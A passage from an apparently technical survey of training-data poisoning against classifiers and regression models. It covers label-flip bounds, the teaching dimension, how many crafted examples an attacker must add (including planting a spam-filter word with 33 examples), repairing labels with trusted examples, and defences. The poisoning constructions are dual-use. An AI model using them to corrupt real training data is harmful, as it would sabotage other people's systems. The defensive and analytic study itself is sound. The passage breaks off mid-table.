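Gupta and colleagues prove that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete. They translate into it the vertex cover problem, which is to find the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. Each point becomes a negative example and each link a positive one. This is meant to ensure that the attacker can obtain the wanted label only by flipping at least one end of every link. But the published proof doesn't account for the classifier's bias. With a bias of −10 and every weight at 5, a classifier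 meets all the conditions without any flips. The result still holds, because adding enough positive examples with all features at zero keeps the bias from going negative and repairs the proof.

Gupta and colleagues compute bounds on the number for large data sets, where computing it exactly is impractical. For the lower bound, they split the training data into pieces, solve each piece exactly and add up the results. The sum can't exceed the true number, because a classifier that solves the whole problem also solves every piece. For the upper bound, they add n + 1 copies of the chosen example with the wanted label and train a classifier on the enlarged set. If the classifier gives the chosen example that label, the number of original labels it gets wrong is an upper bound.

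They tested the method on 15 data sets, made the flips behind each upper bound and retrained. Five of the results, averaged over the test examples, were:

| Data set | Training labels | Lower bound | Upper bound | Retraining gave the wanted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (4 or 0) | 1,404 | 0.03 | 11 (0.8%) | 17% |
| Essay scores (BERT features) | 11,678 | 0 | 351 (3%) | 22% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 (3%) | 33% |
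| Tweets (word counts) | 18,000 | 8 | 4,256 (24%) | 100% |
| Loans | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 (32%) | 93% |

Flipping labels worked least often on the data sets with small upper bounds, so those bounds are less alarming than they look. Retraining gave the wanted label more than 90% of the time on eight of the 15 data sets, and on all eight the upper bound was at least 12% of the labels. On the other seven, the success rate was 61% or lower. A suitable linear classifier exists after the flips, but retraining often produces a different one.

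The definition can also overstate how many labels an attacker must flip, because it counts ordinary training errors as flips. If every linear classifier gets at least 20% of the labels wrong, the definition requires flipping at least 20% of them even to leave a prediction unchanged. On a set of film reviews, the upper bound averaged 1,758 flips. A method by Yang, Xu and Yu, which uses knowledge of the victim's model and loss, needed an average of 67 flips and obtained the wanted label 61% of the time.

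The lower bounds are mostly too weak to reassure a defender. On 11 of the 15 data sets, the average bound was below one label. A likely reason is that a linear classifier can usually fit a piece perfectly when the piece has fewer examples than features, and such a piece adds nothing to the sum.

Gupta and colleagues also tried cleaning the labels beforehand with a method based on nearest neighbours. This raised the average upper bound on two data sets and lowered it on the rest. They suggest the flips may not follow the neighbour structure. The definition may also be a cause, since cleaner labels leave fewer training errors to count.

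### When the exact minimum is easy to find

The minimum number of flips needed to change a prediction is easy to compute exactly if each label makes a fixed contribution to that prediction. Suppose four training examples contribute 5, 4, 3 and −6 to the score of the chosen example. The total is 6, so the prediction is positive. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution, so flipping the label that contributes 5 brings the total down to −4. If one flip is not enough, the attacker achieves the minimum by flipping the label with the next largest positive contribution, and so on until the sign changes.

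Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, use this to compute exact minimums for two kinds of learner. One is regression with a squared penalty, where the model depends linearly on the responses, as the courier firm's slope did. The other is a support vector machine without a bias whose λ is high enough that every example stays within the margin, so every multiplier equals 1 whatever the labels. The learner's own predictions are additive in both cases, whereas Mei and Zhu's gains are additive only because Mei and Zhu hold the target fixed.

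The method also covers very wide neural networks that behave like these learners. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mohgaonkar and colleagues proved that some correct predictions stay correct no matter which 1,000 training labels (2%) are flipped. The strong regularisation that makes this possible can reduce accuracy on clean data.

At ordinary values of λ, one flip can push other examples across the margin and change their multipliers, so the contributions are no longer fixed. Sabanayagam and colleagues solve this harder case exactly by writing it as a mixed-integer linear program. The learner's KKT conditions still hold for any given set of labels, so they can replace the training as before. Yes-or-no variables record which labels the attacker flips and which multipliers are at their limits.

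Exact solutions are feasible only for small problems. Mohgaonkar and colleagues say that the method is practical only for data sets with a few hundred training examples. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) puts the limit at 20 to 40 labels for tasks with two classes.

### Robust learning guards the wrong data

Robust learning, a family of methods that predates Mei and Zhu's paper, prepares a model for altered inputs by minimising its error under the worst changes within some distance. Mei and Zhu argue that it is not a suitable defence against poisoning, because it assumes that the training data are clean and that only the test data will be changed. Given a poisoned training set, a robust learner guards against further changes to data that are already wrong, and Mei and Zhu expect the resulting model to be "highly obtuse".

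Protection against altered test data doesn't guarantee protection against altered training data, though some measures may help with both. Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that stronger regularisation makes a support vector machine less sensitive to both false labels and adversarial changes. They also cite 2025 work by Bal and co-authors that adapted adversarial training to false labels. But they warn that defences without proven guarantees have often failed once attackers adapted to them.

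### Repairing the labels with trusted examples

A defender can also try to find the false labels and correct them. Removing outliers, a defence that researchers have tested on added examples, is of little use when the false labels are consistent with one another. Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, instead rely on a few trusted examples whose labels an expert has checked. They look for new labels Y′ that

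minimise the distance between Y′ and the current labels Y,

subject to the model trained on Y′ giving the trusted examples their correct labels and agreeing with Y′ on the training examples.

An attacker who wants to change one prediction solves nearly the same problem as the defender, but with a false label in place of the trusted ones. The defender gives the changed labels to an expert as suspected errors.

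This method takes the learner's training into account, unlike the greedy attack. To do this, Zhang and colleagues allow soft labels, such as 70% "hired" and 30% "not hired". The distance is then the total share taken from the original labels, and the two conditions become losses in the objective. With a smooth, strongly convex learner, the derivative comes from the KKT conditions, as it did for the spam filter. The algorithm starts with a weight on changes heavy enough that it flags few labels, then repeatedly halves the weight until it has flagged as many as the expert is willing to check. It ranks labels flagged earlier as more suspicious.

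Their introductory example concerns hiring at the Ministry of Magic in the Harry Potter books. Each student has scores for magical heritage and education, both between 0 and 1. The fair rule is to hire anyone with an education score above 0.5, but the historical labels reject well-educated students with little magical heritage, and a model trained on these labels learns the bias. Two trusted examples are too few to learn the fair rule from, but the algorithm used them, with a limit of 12 suspects, to flag rejected students who deserved the job. Two simpler methods also flagged some students with education scores below 0.5. One measures the influence of each label on the predictions for the trusted examples, and the other compares each label with that of the nearest trusted example.

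A regression example shows why retraining helps. Zhang and colleagues drew 100 points from a sine curve, turned one peak of 24 points upside down and supplied three trusted points near one side of it. Their method flagged points throughout the inverted peak, while the simpler methods flagged only those near the trusted points and missed half the peak.

They also ran three larger tests:

| Data | Training labels | False labels | Trusted examples |
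|---|---|---|---|
| German loan applications | 340 | 96 | 40 |
| Adult income | 1,000 | 218 | 40 |
| Handwritten digits | 400 | 133 | 160 |

On the loan and income data, the method found false labels more accurately than all the alternatives. On the digits, it was only slightly better than the influence method at finding false labels, but clearly better at proposing the right correction. It restored more than half of the 133 labels in fewer than 200 attempts.

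Zhang and colleagues had to simulate the errors because they knew of no public data set with documented errors. For the loans, they trained a classifier on 620 applicants over the age of 25 and counted a label as false if it disagreed with that classifier. Some of the 96 "false" labels may be mistakes by the classifier. The digit test had a generous number of trusted images, two for every five in the training set. None of the false labels in these tests came from an attacker trying to avoid discovery.

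### When the repair goes wrong

A model can contradict a trusted example even if every training label is right. Zhang and colleagues describe three such cases:

- The model is too simple, such as a straight boundary where the true one is curved.
- The trusted examples lie in a region with little training data, so the model has to extrapolate.
- The labels near the boundary are naturally noisy, and a flexible model with too little regularisation fits the noise.

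In each case, the algorithm flags correct labels. An expert who checks them and finds nothing wrong should therefore look for a fault elsewhere in the training process.

Trusted examples can also be uninformative. Suppose the two trusted students both had the highest magical heritage, and one was well educated and hired while the other was uneducated and rejected. The biased model would have classified both correctly, so they would not have revealed its bias. The size of the training set is also limited, because every step requires retraining the learner. In 2018 the software could handle a few thousand training examples.

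Recovering the original data after an attack is a harder problem. Zhu ended his 2018 slides by asking when a defender who solves the repair problem gets that data back. For the lake data, this happens if the defender knows the true slope and both sides measure effort by squared changes, because the smallest repair then reverses the attack exactly. If the defender knows only that the slope was negative, the smallest repair tilts the flat line very slightly and leaves almost all of the falsification in place.

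Labels have the same problem. If an attacker needed 20 flips to change a prediction, undoing one can be enough to change it back, which leaves 19 false labels in the data. The repair may even flip a correct label. In the case with four contributions, the contributions after the attack are −5, 4, 3 and −6. Flipping either negative label restores the prediction, but the one contributing −6 has more influence and was already correct.

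Zhang and colleagues' algorithm reduces this risk because it keeps flagging labels up to the expert's limit and requires the new labels to agree with the retrained model. More trusted examples would also rule out more wrong repairs. Zhang and colleagues did not establish how many trusted examples a defender needs, or which ones, to be sure of finding the false labels.

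## How few examples can teach a model from nothing

The teaching dimension is the smallest number of examples a teacher needs to teach a learner the target model, starting from an empty training set. Its exact value is known for several common learners, whereas the number of trusted examples a defender needs is unknown. If an attacker's effort is measured by the number of examples and the training set contains no clean data, the teaching dimension is also the least effort that can succeed.

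### The classic definition

Goldman and Kearns defined the teaching dimension for a class of rules, each of which labels every item positive or negative. A teaching set for a rule is a set of labelled items that fits that rule and no other in the class. The rule's teaching dimension is the size of its smallest teaching set. The teaching dimension of the class is the largest teaching dimension of any rule in it.

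*The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2016) illustrates this with the integers from 1 to 10. Each rule labels numbers below a threshold negative and the rest positive, and the threshold can be any integer from 1 to 11. To teach a threshold of 9, the teacher labels 8 as negative, which rules out every threshold up to 8, and 9 as positive, which rules out 10 and 11. Thresholds 1 and 11 take only one example each. Labelling 10 as negative, for instance, leaves only 11. The most examples any threshold needs is two, so the teaching dimension of the class is two.

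The learner in this definition, which theorists call a version-space learner, keeps every rule that fits the data, and teaching succeeds when only one rule is left. Liu and Zhu warn that the classic teaching dimension depends on this learner as well as on the class of rules, although it can look like a property of the class alone. They show this with a class of rules that can be described using ten emails, at most one of which is spam. If there is a spam email, the teacher needs to show only that one, but if there is none, the teacher has to show all ten, because after nine the last could still be spam.

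Other learners need fewer examples to learn the same rule. Balbach designed a learner that assumes its teacher is helpful. If there were any spam, such a teacher would show it and need only that one example, so the learner returns "no spam" after two legitimate emails. Zilles and co-authors designed a learner that returns "no spam" after one legitimate email. The teaching dimension of "no spam" is therefore ten, two or one, depending on the learner.

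### Exact teaching on the real line

If the threshold can be any real number, the teaching dimension for a version-space learner rises from two to infinity. A finite training set always leaves a gap between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one, and every threshold in that gap fits the data. Two examples can make the gap as small as the teacher likes.

A learner that optimises selects among these thresholds. A support vector machine (SVM) that allows no training errors puts its boundary midway between the two nearest examples with opposite labels. For any positive ε, a negative example at θ* − ε and a positive one at θ* + ε therefore teach it θ* exactly. Zhu and colleagues describe the same lesson in more dimensions, where the teacher picks two points so that the target boundary bisects the line between them at a right angle. Infinitely many pairs meet this condition.

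For an SVM that tolerates training errors, like the one in the wine attack, the two examples must be at least √(2λ) apart, or about 1.41 when λ = 1. If they are closer, both are inside the margin, and a small shift in the bias raises the loss on one example by exactly as much as it lowers the loss on the other, so several thresholds tie for the lowest loss.

### One, four and fifteen

Liu and Zhu calculated the teaching dimension of ridge regression (the courier firm's learner), the SVM and logistic regression. All three learners choose θ by minimising the total loss plus (λ/2)‖θ‖². In the simplest case, the learner has no bias term, so its score for an example is x·θ.

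| Learner | Fewest examples that teach exactly θ* | When λ = 1 and ‖θ*‖² = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1 | 1 |
| SVM | ⌈λ‖θ*‖²⌉ | 4 |
| Logistic regression | ⌈λ‖θ*‖²/τ_max⌉ | 15 |

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number, and τ_max is a constant of about 0.2785. The formulas apply to any target except zero, which the penalty produces without any examples.

### Why logistic regression needs fifteen

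Let tᵢ = yᵢ(xᵢ·θ*) be the score that the target model gives to the correct label of example i. The target model gives the wrong label a probability of 1/(1 + e^tᵢ). The proof of the logistic formula has four steps.

1. Write the stationarity equation at θ*. The learner returns θ* only if the total pull of the examples balances the pull of the regulariser:

   λθ* = Σ yᵢxᵢ / (1 + e^tᵢ).

2. Take the inner product of both sides with θ*. This replaces an equation between vectors with an equation between numbers:

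   λ‖θ*‖² = Σ tᵢ / (1 + e^tᵢ).

   Each term on the right is the share that one example contributes.

3. Bound the shares. The function t/(1 + e^t) never exceeds τ_max, so n examples contribute at most nτ_max. The teacher therefore needs at least λ‖θ*‖²/τ_max examples, rounded up.

4. Show that this many are enough. Use n identical examples with the label +1 and features x = tθ*/‖θ*‖², where t solves t/(1 + e^t) = λ‖θ*‖²/n. A solution exists because the right-hand side is no larger than τ_max. With these examples, the total pull in step 1 is exactly λθ*. The learner's objective has only one lowest point, so the learner returns θ*.

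For a one-dimensional target of 2 with λ = 1, each of the 15 examples must contribute 4/15, or about 0.267. Placing them all at x ≈ 0.485 does this.

The constant τ_max reflects the trade-off between an example's leverage and the model's confidence about it, which also appeared in the spam filter attack. The share is the product of the first two columns below.

| Score for the correct label, t | Probability of the wrong label | Share |
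|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.731 | −0.731 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.189 |
| 1.28 | 0.218 | 0.278 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.142 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.033 |

The share peaks where its slope is zero, at (t − 1)e^t = 1. The solution is t ≈ 1.2785, where the share equals t − 1, or about 0.2785. The most useful example is therefore one that the target model classifies correctly with about 78% probability. An example that the target gets wrong has a negative share and makes the lesson longer.

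Rearranging the inequality in step 3 shows that any set of n examples can make this learner's weight vector at most √(nτ_max/λ) long. When λ = 1, one example cannot push a one-dimensional weight above about 0.528. The single example in the section on logistic regression reached this maximum near x = 2.4.

Because of the square root, doubling the length of the target takes about four times as many examples. Accepting a slightly shorter model reduces the number of examples only a little. Fourteen examples can push the weight to 1.97, just short of the target of 2, while reaching half the target takes four examples.

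### The same argument for the other two learners

In an SVM, the multiplier aᵢ replaces the probability of the wrong label. It is at most 1 and is zero outside the margin, so each example's share, aᵢtᵢ, is at most 1, and the teacher needs at least λ‖θ*‖² examples. Liu and Zhu again reach this bound with identical examples. For a target of 2 with λ = 1, they use four positive examples at x = 0.5, which is on the margin. With the same target and λ, logistic regression needs about 3.6 times as many examples, apart from rounding.

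Squared loss has no such ceiling, so one example can teach ridge regression any target, as it could with the courier firm. For any number of features, the example is

x = aθ* and y = a‖θ*‖² + λ/a,

where a is any number except zero and the term λ/a cancels the regulariser. With λ = 1 and ‖θ*‖² = 4, the response is 5 when a = 1, where the target model would predict 4, and 40.1 instead of 40 when a = 10. An example with large features hardly has to depart from the target at all.

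This departure conflicts with an older definition of honest teaching. According to Liu and Zhu, Goldman and Mathias counted a training set as free of collusion only if its examples fit the target and it would still work after more such examples were added. Ridge regression fails both conditions. Liu and Zhu therefore drop the idea of collusion. In their view, the learner publishes its algorithm, the teacher finds the smallest training set that produces the target, and the only open question is which algorithms count as reasonable learners. This suits the study of attacks, because the victim's software is fixed and the attacker has no reason to avoid odd training sets.

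### Adding a bias term

Most real classifiers have a bias b as well as weights w, and training usually penalises only the weights. The examples alone must then determine the bias.

Ridge regression needs two examples in this case, unless the target weights w* are all zero, when one is enough. The line through the two examples must be parallel to w*. One response is λ/a above the target model's prediction and the other is λ/a below it, where a is now the distance between the examples divided by the length of w*. These errors cancel in the equation for the bias but add up in the equation for the weights.

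For the two classifiers, the effects of the positive and negative examples on the bias must cancel. Liu and Zhu use equal numbers of each, with all the positive examples at one point and all the negative ones at another. This takes 2⌈λ‖w*‖²/2⌉ examples for the SVM and 2⌈λ‖w*‖²/(2τ_max)⌉ for logistic regression. Their lower bounds are the formulas for the case without a bias, with w* in place of θ*. The upper and lower bounds differ by at most one, because rounding up half a number and doubling the result can give one more than rounding up the number itself. Liu and Zhu left the exact value open and suspected that the gap was a technicality.

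For the SVM, the gap closes because the multipliers of the positive examples must have the same sum as those of the negative examples. With an odd number of examples, one group is smaller and limits both sums. Five examples, for instance, can contribute no more than four can, since one group has at most two members. The extra example therefore doesn't help, and Liu and Zhu's construction is the smallest possible.

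Logistic regression is more flexible, because examples with unequal pulls on the bias can still contribute nearly the maximum share. When λ = 1 and ‖w*‖² = 4, Liu and Zhu's construction uses 16 examples, but eight positive and seven negative examples are enough, so the teaching dimension is 15, the same as without a bias. The number of examples must be even only when teaching the target takes nearly the maximum share from every example.

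### Teaching only the decision boundary

A classifier with weights θ* and one with weights ½θ* label every item the same way, because halving a score does not change its sign. A teacher who only needs the learner's labels to match those of θ* can therefore teach a much shorter weight vector that points in the same direction. Liu and Zhu show that one example is then enough for an SVM or logistic regression without a bias, and two are enough with a bias, whatever the values of λ and ‖θ*‖.

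Without a bias, a single positive example pulls the weights in its own direction. An example in the direction of θ* therefore produces weights that point in the same direction as θ*, however short the example vector is.

Such a model may not be useful to an attacker whose victim uses the probabilities. When λ = 1, one example can produce a logistic regression weight vector of length at most 0.528. The model would then assign a probability of at most 63% to an item whose feature vector has length 1. A mail system that blocks only messages with a spam probability above 90% would let such a message through, even if the model labeled it as spam.

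### What the counts mean for an attacker

Liu and Zhu say the teaching dimension measures how difficult poisoning is. By this standard, stronger regularisation makes a fixed set of weights harder to teach, because the number of examples needed for both classifiers grows in proportion to λ. The spam filter in Mei and Zhu's experiment had λ = 100, so teaching such a filter from nothing to have weights with a squared length of 1 would take 360 examples.

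This protection disappears if the attacker's target shrinks as λ grows. For example, the learner in the section on label flips has ten clean examples, all at x = 1 with the label +1. An attacker who can replace the whole training set might want the learner to end up with the opposite of the weight that the clean data would have produced.

| λ | Weight from the clean data | Attacker's target | Examples needed to teach the target |
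|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.63 | −1.63 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 6 |
| 100 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 1 |

Stronger regularisation also shortens the clean model's weight vector. If an attacker wants a vector of the same length pointing in the opposite direction, that target shrinks too and takes fewer examples to teach, so the formula for a fixed target overstates the protection that regularisation gives.

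The number of features does not appear in any of the formulas. If the model has no bias term, the teaching examples can all lie in the direction of θ*, and the penalty keeps the weights at zero in every other direction. A learner with a million features can therefore be as easy to teach as one with a single feature. Without the penalty, Liu and Zhu's general bound requires at least as many examples as there are parameters, because the data alone must determine each one. The number of features can also matter indirectly, because a target with many sizeable weights has a large ‖θ*‖².

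Other kinds of learner need more examples as the dimension grows. Zhu and colleagues consider one that fits a d-dimensional Gaussian distribution using the mean and covariance of its data. The teacher needs d + 1 points, the corners of a d-dimensional tetrahedron, because fewer points would give the estimated distribution no spread in some direction.

The number of features also affects the VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich a class of rules is. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way, and for linear boundaries with a bias it is one more than the number of features. Goldman and Kearns showed that it can be larger or smaller than the classic teaching dimension. The rules about ten emails, for example, have a VC dimension of 1 and a classic teaching dimension of 10. It is still unknown whether every finite class with VC dimension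 d contains a rule with a teaching set of size proportional to d. If so, this would also settle a question from Simon and Zilles (2015), in *Open Problem*, about the recursive teaching dimension, which measures how many examples are needed when the teacher and learner deal with the easiest rules first and then remove them from the class. The best known general bound is of order d². Proofs of such bounds build a teaching set greedily, each time adding the k labelled points that rule out the most alternatives. Compton, Pabbaraju and Zhivotovskiy (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions*, proved that if k is only a small fraction of d, the resulting set can keep growing with the number of rules even when d stays fixed. This rules out one way of proving that a bound proportional to d always holds, but it does not refute the claim, since their classes do contain rules with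 small teaching sets. In November 2026, Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, still cited a bound of order d² for the recursive teaching dimension.

Squared loss gives no protection by this measure, because one example can teach any target at any λ. Limiting the responses helps, and Liu and Zhu's general bound accounts for which responses the learner will accept. If no response can exceed Y in absolute value, each example in ridge regression contributes at most Y²/4 toward the required λ‖θ*‖², so the attacker needs at least 4λ‖θ*‖²/Y² examples. With Y = 1, λ = 1 and ‖θ*‖² = 4, the minimum rises from 1 to 16. The limit helps only if it is tight compared with the responses needed to teach the target, and a tight limit may also exclude honest data.

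### Where the counts stop applying

The biggest assumption is that the training set starts empty. A poisoner usually adds examples to clean data, which also influences the model and can raise or lower the number of examples needed.

Liu and Zhu also let the teacher use any feature values. Limits on real inputs can raise the number of examples needed. Suppose the learner rejects any example with a feature larger than 0.1 in absolute value. For a one-dimensional logistic target of 2, the score t can then be at most 0.2, which limits the share of each example to about 0.09 and raises the minimum from 15 examples to 45. A teacher who has to choose from a fixed pool of real examples may have no exact teaching set, a case Liu and Zhu did not study.

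Their constructions use identical examples, but removing duplicates does not force the attacker to use more examples if there are at least two features. The attacker can move each example in any direction that leaves its score under the target unchanged, as long as the moves add up to zero. The examples' combined effect on the learner stays the same, so all 15 can look different and the learner still returns θ*.

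The counts also assume that the learner sums the losses and keeps λ fixed as the training set grows. Some software averages the losses instead. If the learner minimises the average loss plus (c/2)‖θ‖², the effective λ is cn, and the number of examples cancels out of the inequality for logistic regression, leaving c‖θ*‖² ≤ τ_max. If the model has no bias term, a target that satisfies this inequality needs only one example. No training set can teach a longer target. With c = 0.1, for example, the length of the weight vector can't exceed 1.67, however many examples are used.

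## How many examples must be added to clean data

A poisoner who adds examples to a victim's clean data must counteract those data, which mostly pull the model away from the attacker's target. For logistic regression, Liu and Zhu's argument extends to this case with one extra term. Their paper covers the case without clean data, and *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) covers the case without a regulariser. Neither gives the combined formula derived below.

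### The minimum for one target

The learner is again logistic regression without a bias term. Let G be the gradient of the summed loss on the n clean examples, taken at the target θ*:

G = −Σ yᵢxᵢ / (1 + e^tᵢ), where tᵢ = yᵢ(xᵢ·θ*).

The vector v = G + λθ* is then the combined pull of the clean data and the regulariser away from the target. The learner returns θ* only if the m added examples supply exactly the opposite pull:

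v = Σ yⱼxⱼ / (1 + e^tⱼ), summing over the added examples.

Taking the inner product of both sides with θ* gives

⟨θ*, v⟩ = Σ tⱼ / (1 + e^tⱼ).

As in the proof without clean data, no term on the right can exceed τ_max, or about 0.2785. The attacker therefore needs

m ≥ ⟨θ*, v⟩ / τ_max.

Identical examples reach this number, rounded up. Suppose every added example has the label +1 and features x = cv, for some positive number c. Together, m such examples supply the pull v if

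mc / (1 + e^(c⟨θ*, v⟩)) = 1.

If ⟨θ*, v⟩ is positive, substituting t = c⟨θ*, v⟩ turns the equation into t/(1 + e^t) = ⟨θ*, v⟩/m, which has a solution exactly when the right-hand side is at most τ_max. If ⟨θ*, v⟩ is zero, one example with c = 2 is enough, and if v is zero, the clean data already produce the target. If ⟨θ*, v⟩ is negative, the left-hand side of the original equation grows from zero without limit as c increases, so some value of c works with a single example. In all these cases training returns θ*, as it did without clean data.

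Without clean data, v is λθ*, and the minimum is Liu and Zhu's λ‖θ*‖²/τ_max. With λ = 0, the minimum is ⟨θ*, G⟩/τ_max. Dividing this by n gives the threshold of Lu and colleagues, who count added examples as a fraction of the clean ones. An attacker who adds a smaller fraction cannot reach the target, whatever the added examples are.

The paper's smallest example has three clean points, two positive and one negative, and a constant feature that acts as a bias. The other feature carries no information, so the learner gives every item odds of 2 to 1 of being positive. If the attacker wants odds of 4 to 1, the threshold is two added examples, or about 67% of the clean training set. This matches a direct count, since two more positive points at the centre would make four positives to one negative.

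In a model with an ordinary bias term, the lower bound still holds if G includes the derivative with respect to the bias. Identical examples may no longer reach the bound, because the attacker cannot choose the value of the constant feature.

### Reversing a weight and planting a new one

Suppose the clean data are 1,000 identical examples at x = 1 with the label +1, and λ = 1. The learned weight is about 5.2, and the attacker wants it to be −1. At the target weight, the model assigns a probability of 0.731 to the wrong label for each clean example, so G is −731.1 and v is −732.1. The attacker must add 732.1/0.2785 examples, which rounds up to 2,629. These would all lie close to x = 1.28, have the label −1, and make up 72% of the final training set.

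Suppose a spammer makes up a word that appears in none of the victim's clean emails. Legitimate mail is labelled +1, and the spammer wants the word to have a weight of 3 and the other weights to stay the same. At that weight, each unit of the word's feature multiplies the odds that an email is legitimate by about 20. Because the clean emails don't contain the word, their gradient with respect to the other weights is unchanged, and the regulariser still cancels it. The only nonzero entry of v is then a 3 for the new word, so ⟨θ*, v⟩ is 9. With λ = 1, the spammer needs to add 33 examples, however many clean emails the victim has.

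The difference depends on which clean examples the target model scores differently from the clean model. Only these examples add to v, because the pulls of the clean data and the regulariser cancel at the clean model. Reversing the weight changes the score of every clean example, so doubling the clean data almost doubles the number of examples that must be added. Planting the new word changes no clean email's score. If the word does appear in a few clean emails, the number depends on those few and not on the thousands without it.

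Moving a weight towards zero can also take few examples. To halve the first learner's weight from 5.2 to 2.6, the attacker needs only one, at x = 66.5 with the label −1. Here ⟨θ*, v⟩ is negative because the clean data would support a larger weight than the target's. The attacker only has to cancel the clean data's excess pull, and the pull of an example that the target misclassifies is limited only by the size of its features.

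These counts assume that λ stays fixed as the training set grows. If the learner averages its losses, the effective λ is c(n + m), where c is now the weight of the penalty. The added examples themselves then strengthen the regulariser, and the minimum becomes

m ≥ (⟨θ*, G⟩ + cn‖θ*‖²) / (τ_max − c‖θ*‖²),

provided the denominator is positive. If it is zero or negative, the attacker may be unable to reach the target at all. Let c be 0.001, so that λ is 1 for a clean set of 1,000, and suppose the filter's other weights are all zero. Planting the new word then takes 34 additions with 1,000 clean emails but 33,400 with a million, or about 3.3% in both cases. Reversing the weight takes 2,639 additions instead of 2,629, since the clean examples already accounted for nearly all of that cost.

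The number also depends on the loss function. With squared error, one added example is still enough for any target. In a test on synthetic data, the attack by Lu and colleagues reached the same line however few points it added, but it placed them farther from the clean data when it added fewer. With the hinge loss of a support vector machine, an added example contributes at most 1 instead of 0.2785. Reversing the weight then takes 1,001 additions, and planting the new word takes at most nine.

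### Comparing the target with a rival model

Suya and colleagues derive their lower bound without using gradients. They compare the target with any other model, which can be called a rival. On the clean data alone, the rival may have a lower value of the learner's objective than the target. The added examples must make up this difference, or training would prefer the rival. Each example can favour the target by only so much, so dividing the difference by this maximum gives a lower bound. For a learner with a fixed λ, the bound is

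m ≥ (F(θ*) − F(θ)) / max [ℓ(x, y, θ) − ℓ(x, y, θ*)],

where F is the learner's objective on the clean data, θ is the rival, and the maximum covers all the examples that the attacker may add. (The published version has extra terms because its regulariser gets heavier with each addition.) Every rival gives a valid bound, so one can try many and keep the largest.

For the reversed weight, a natural rival is a weight of zero. The clean objective is 693 for this rival and 1,314 for the target, a difference of 621. The rival's loss is 0.693 on every example and the target's loss is never negative, so each added example reduces this difference by at most 0.693. The attacker therefore needs at least 896 additions. A rival of −0.5 raises the bound to 1,804, and the bound approaches the exact minimum of 2,629 as the rival approaches −1. The formula with τ_max is a special case of this comparison in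 which the rival is a slightly shrunken copy of the target.

Suya and colleagues computed these bounds for support vector machines, using the intermediate models from their attack as rivals. The bounds apply to the models the attack produced, which were close to the intended targets.

| Attacker's goal | Clean examples | Lower bound | Examples the attack added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassify one group of low earners | 15,682 | 1,667 | 1,866 |
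| 5% errors on the digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 874 | 1,737 |
| 10% errors on the digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 3,850 | 5,458 |
| 15% errors on the digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 4,904 | 6,192 |
| 10% errors on photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 15 | 32 |
| 30% errors on photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 83 | 169 |

On the income data, the attack used only 12% more examples than the bound, so it was close to optimal. On the photographs, it used about twice the bound. Suya and colleagues suspect a more efficient attack exists there, because the bound peaked midway through the run. The bound itself might also be too low, since they tried only the rivals on the attack's path.

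They did not report bounds for logistic regression. The maximum in the denominator is hard to find for that learner, and an underestimate would make the bound too high to be valid. The formula with τ_max avoids this search.

### What happened below the threshold

Lu and colleagues tested their threshold on image classifiers. They made each target by directly changing a trained model's parameters to lower its accuracy. They then searched for added images whose gradients would cancel the gradient of the clean data at the target, adjusting the pixels but keeping the original labels. Finally, they retrained the model from scratch on the clean data and the added images.

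| Model and data | Clean accuracy | Points lost by the target | Two-class threshold | Points lost at 3% added | At 10% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 92.4% | 70.9 | 115% | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 |
| Three-layer network, digits | 98.0% | 20.0 | 248% | 6.1 | 9.8 | 12.1 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 99.1% | 24.8 | 98% | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 21.7 | 129% | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 |
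| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.7% | 24.8 | 108% | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 |

When the attacker added as much data as the threshold specified, the poisoned models did almost as badly as the targets. Logistic regression, for example, lost 69.7 points. But additions far below the threshold also did serious damage. Logistic regression lost 23 points when the attacker added 3%, and it lost nearly as many at 10% as at 100%.

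The thresholds in the table are also not proven limits for these data, because they come from the formula for two classes. Lu and colleagues found that formula to be a better guide in practice, but the bound they prove for more classes is about four times lower for the digits and CIFAR-10, and about 11 times lower for TinyImageNet. For logistic regression on the digits, the target therefore needs at least 29% added data, not 115%. For a neural network, the bound is only a necessary condition, so exceeding it may not be enough.

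One of their own results shows that the two-class formula can give too high a threshold. The formula gives 233% for a target digit classifier that an earlier attack had produced with 100% added data.

The formula is exact for two classes if the attacker can choose any input. On a synthetic data set of 200 points, the search reduced accuracy from 100% to zero once the number of added examples reached the threshold for the chosen target, and it failed to reach the target with fewer. Results were similar on 10-dimensional synthetic data and on the digits 1 and 7, although the search had more trouble reaching the target as the number of features grew. A failed search alone would not prove that a target is unreachable, but here the proof shows that the target cannot be reached below the threshold.

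The experiments also show that earlier attacks did little damage partly because the methods were weak. With 3% added data, the earlier method that Lu and colleagues consider among the most effective against neural networks lowered the accuracy of these five models by 1.1 to 5.5 points, while their own lowered it by 6.1 to 23 points. Replacing a random 3% of the clean data instead of adding to it made little difference. For logistic regression, the drop rose from 23.0 to 23.1 points.

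### Defences in the same tests

Lu and colleagues then tried several defences on the digits. The most effective at removing the added images was Sever, which discards the training examples whose gradients stand out most. It discarded as many examples as the attacker had added, a number that a real victim would have to guess. They also tried clipping the added images so that their pixels stayed within the range of the clean data. For logistic regression, the losses in accuracy were:

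| Data added | No defence | Sever | Clipping | Clipping and Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
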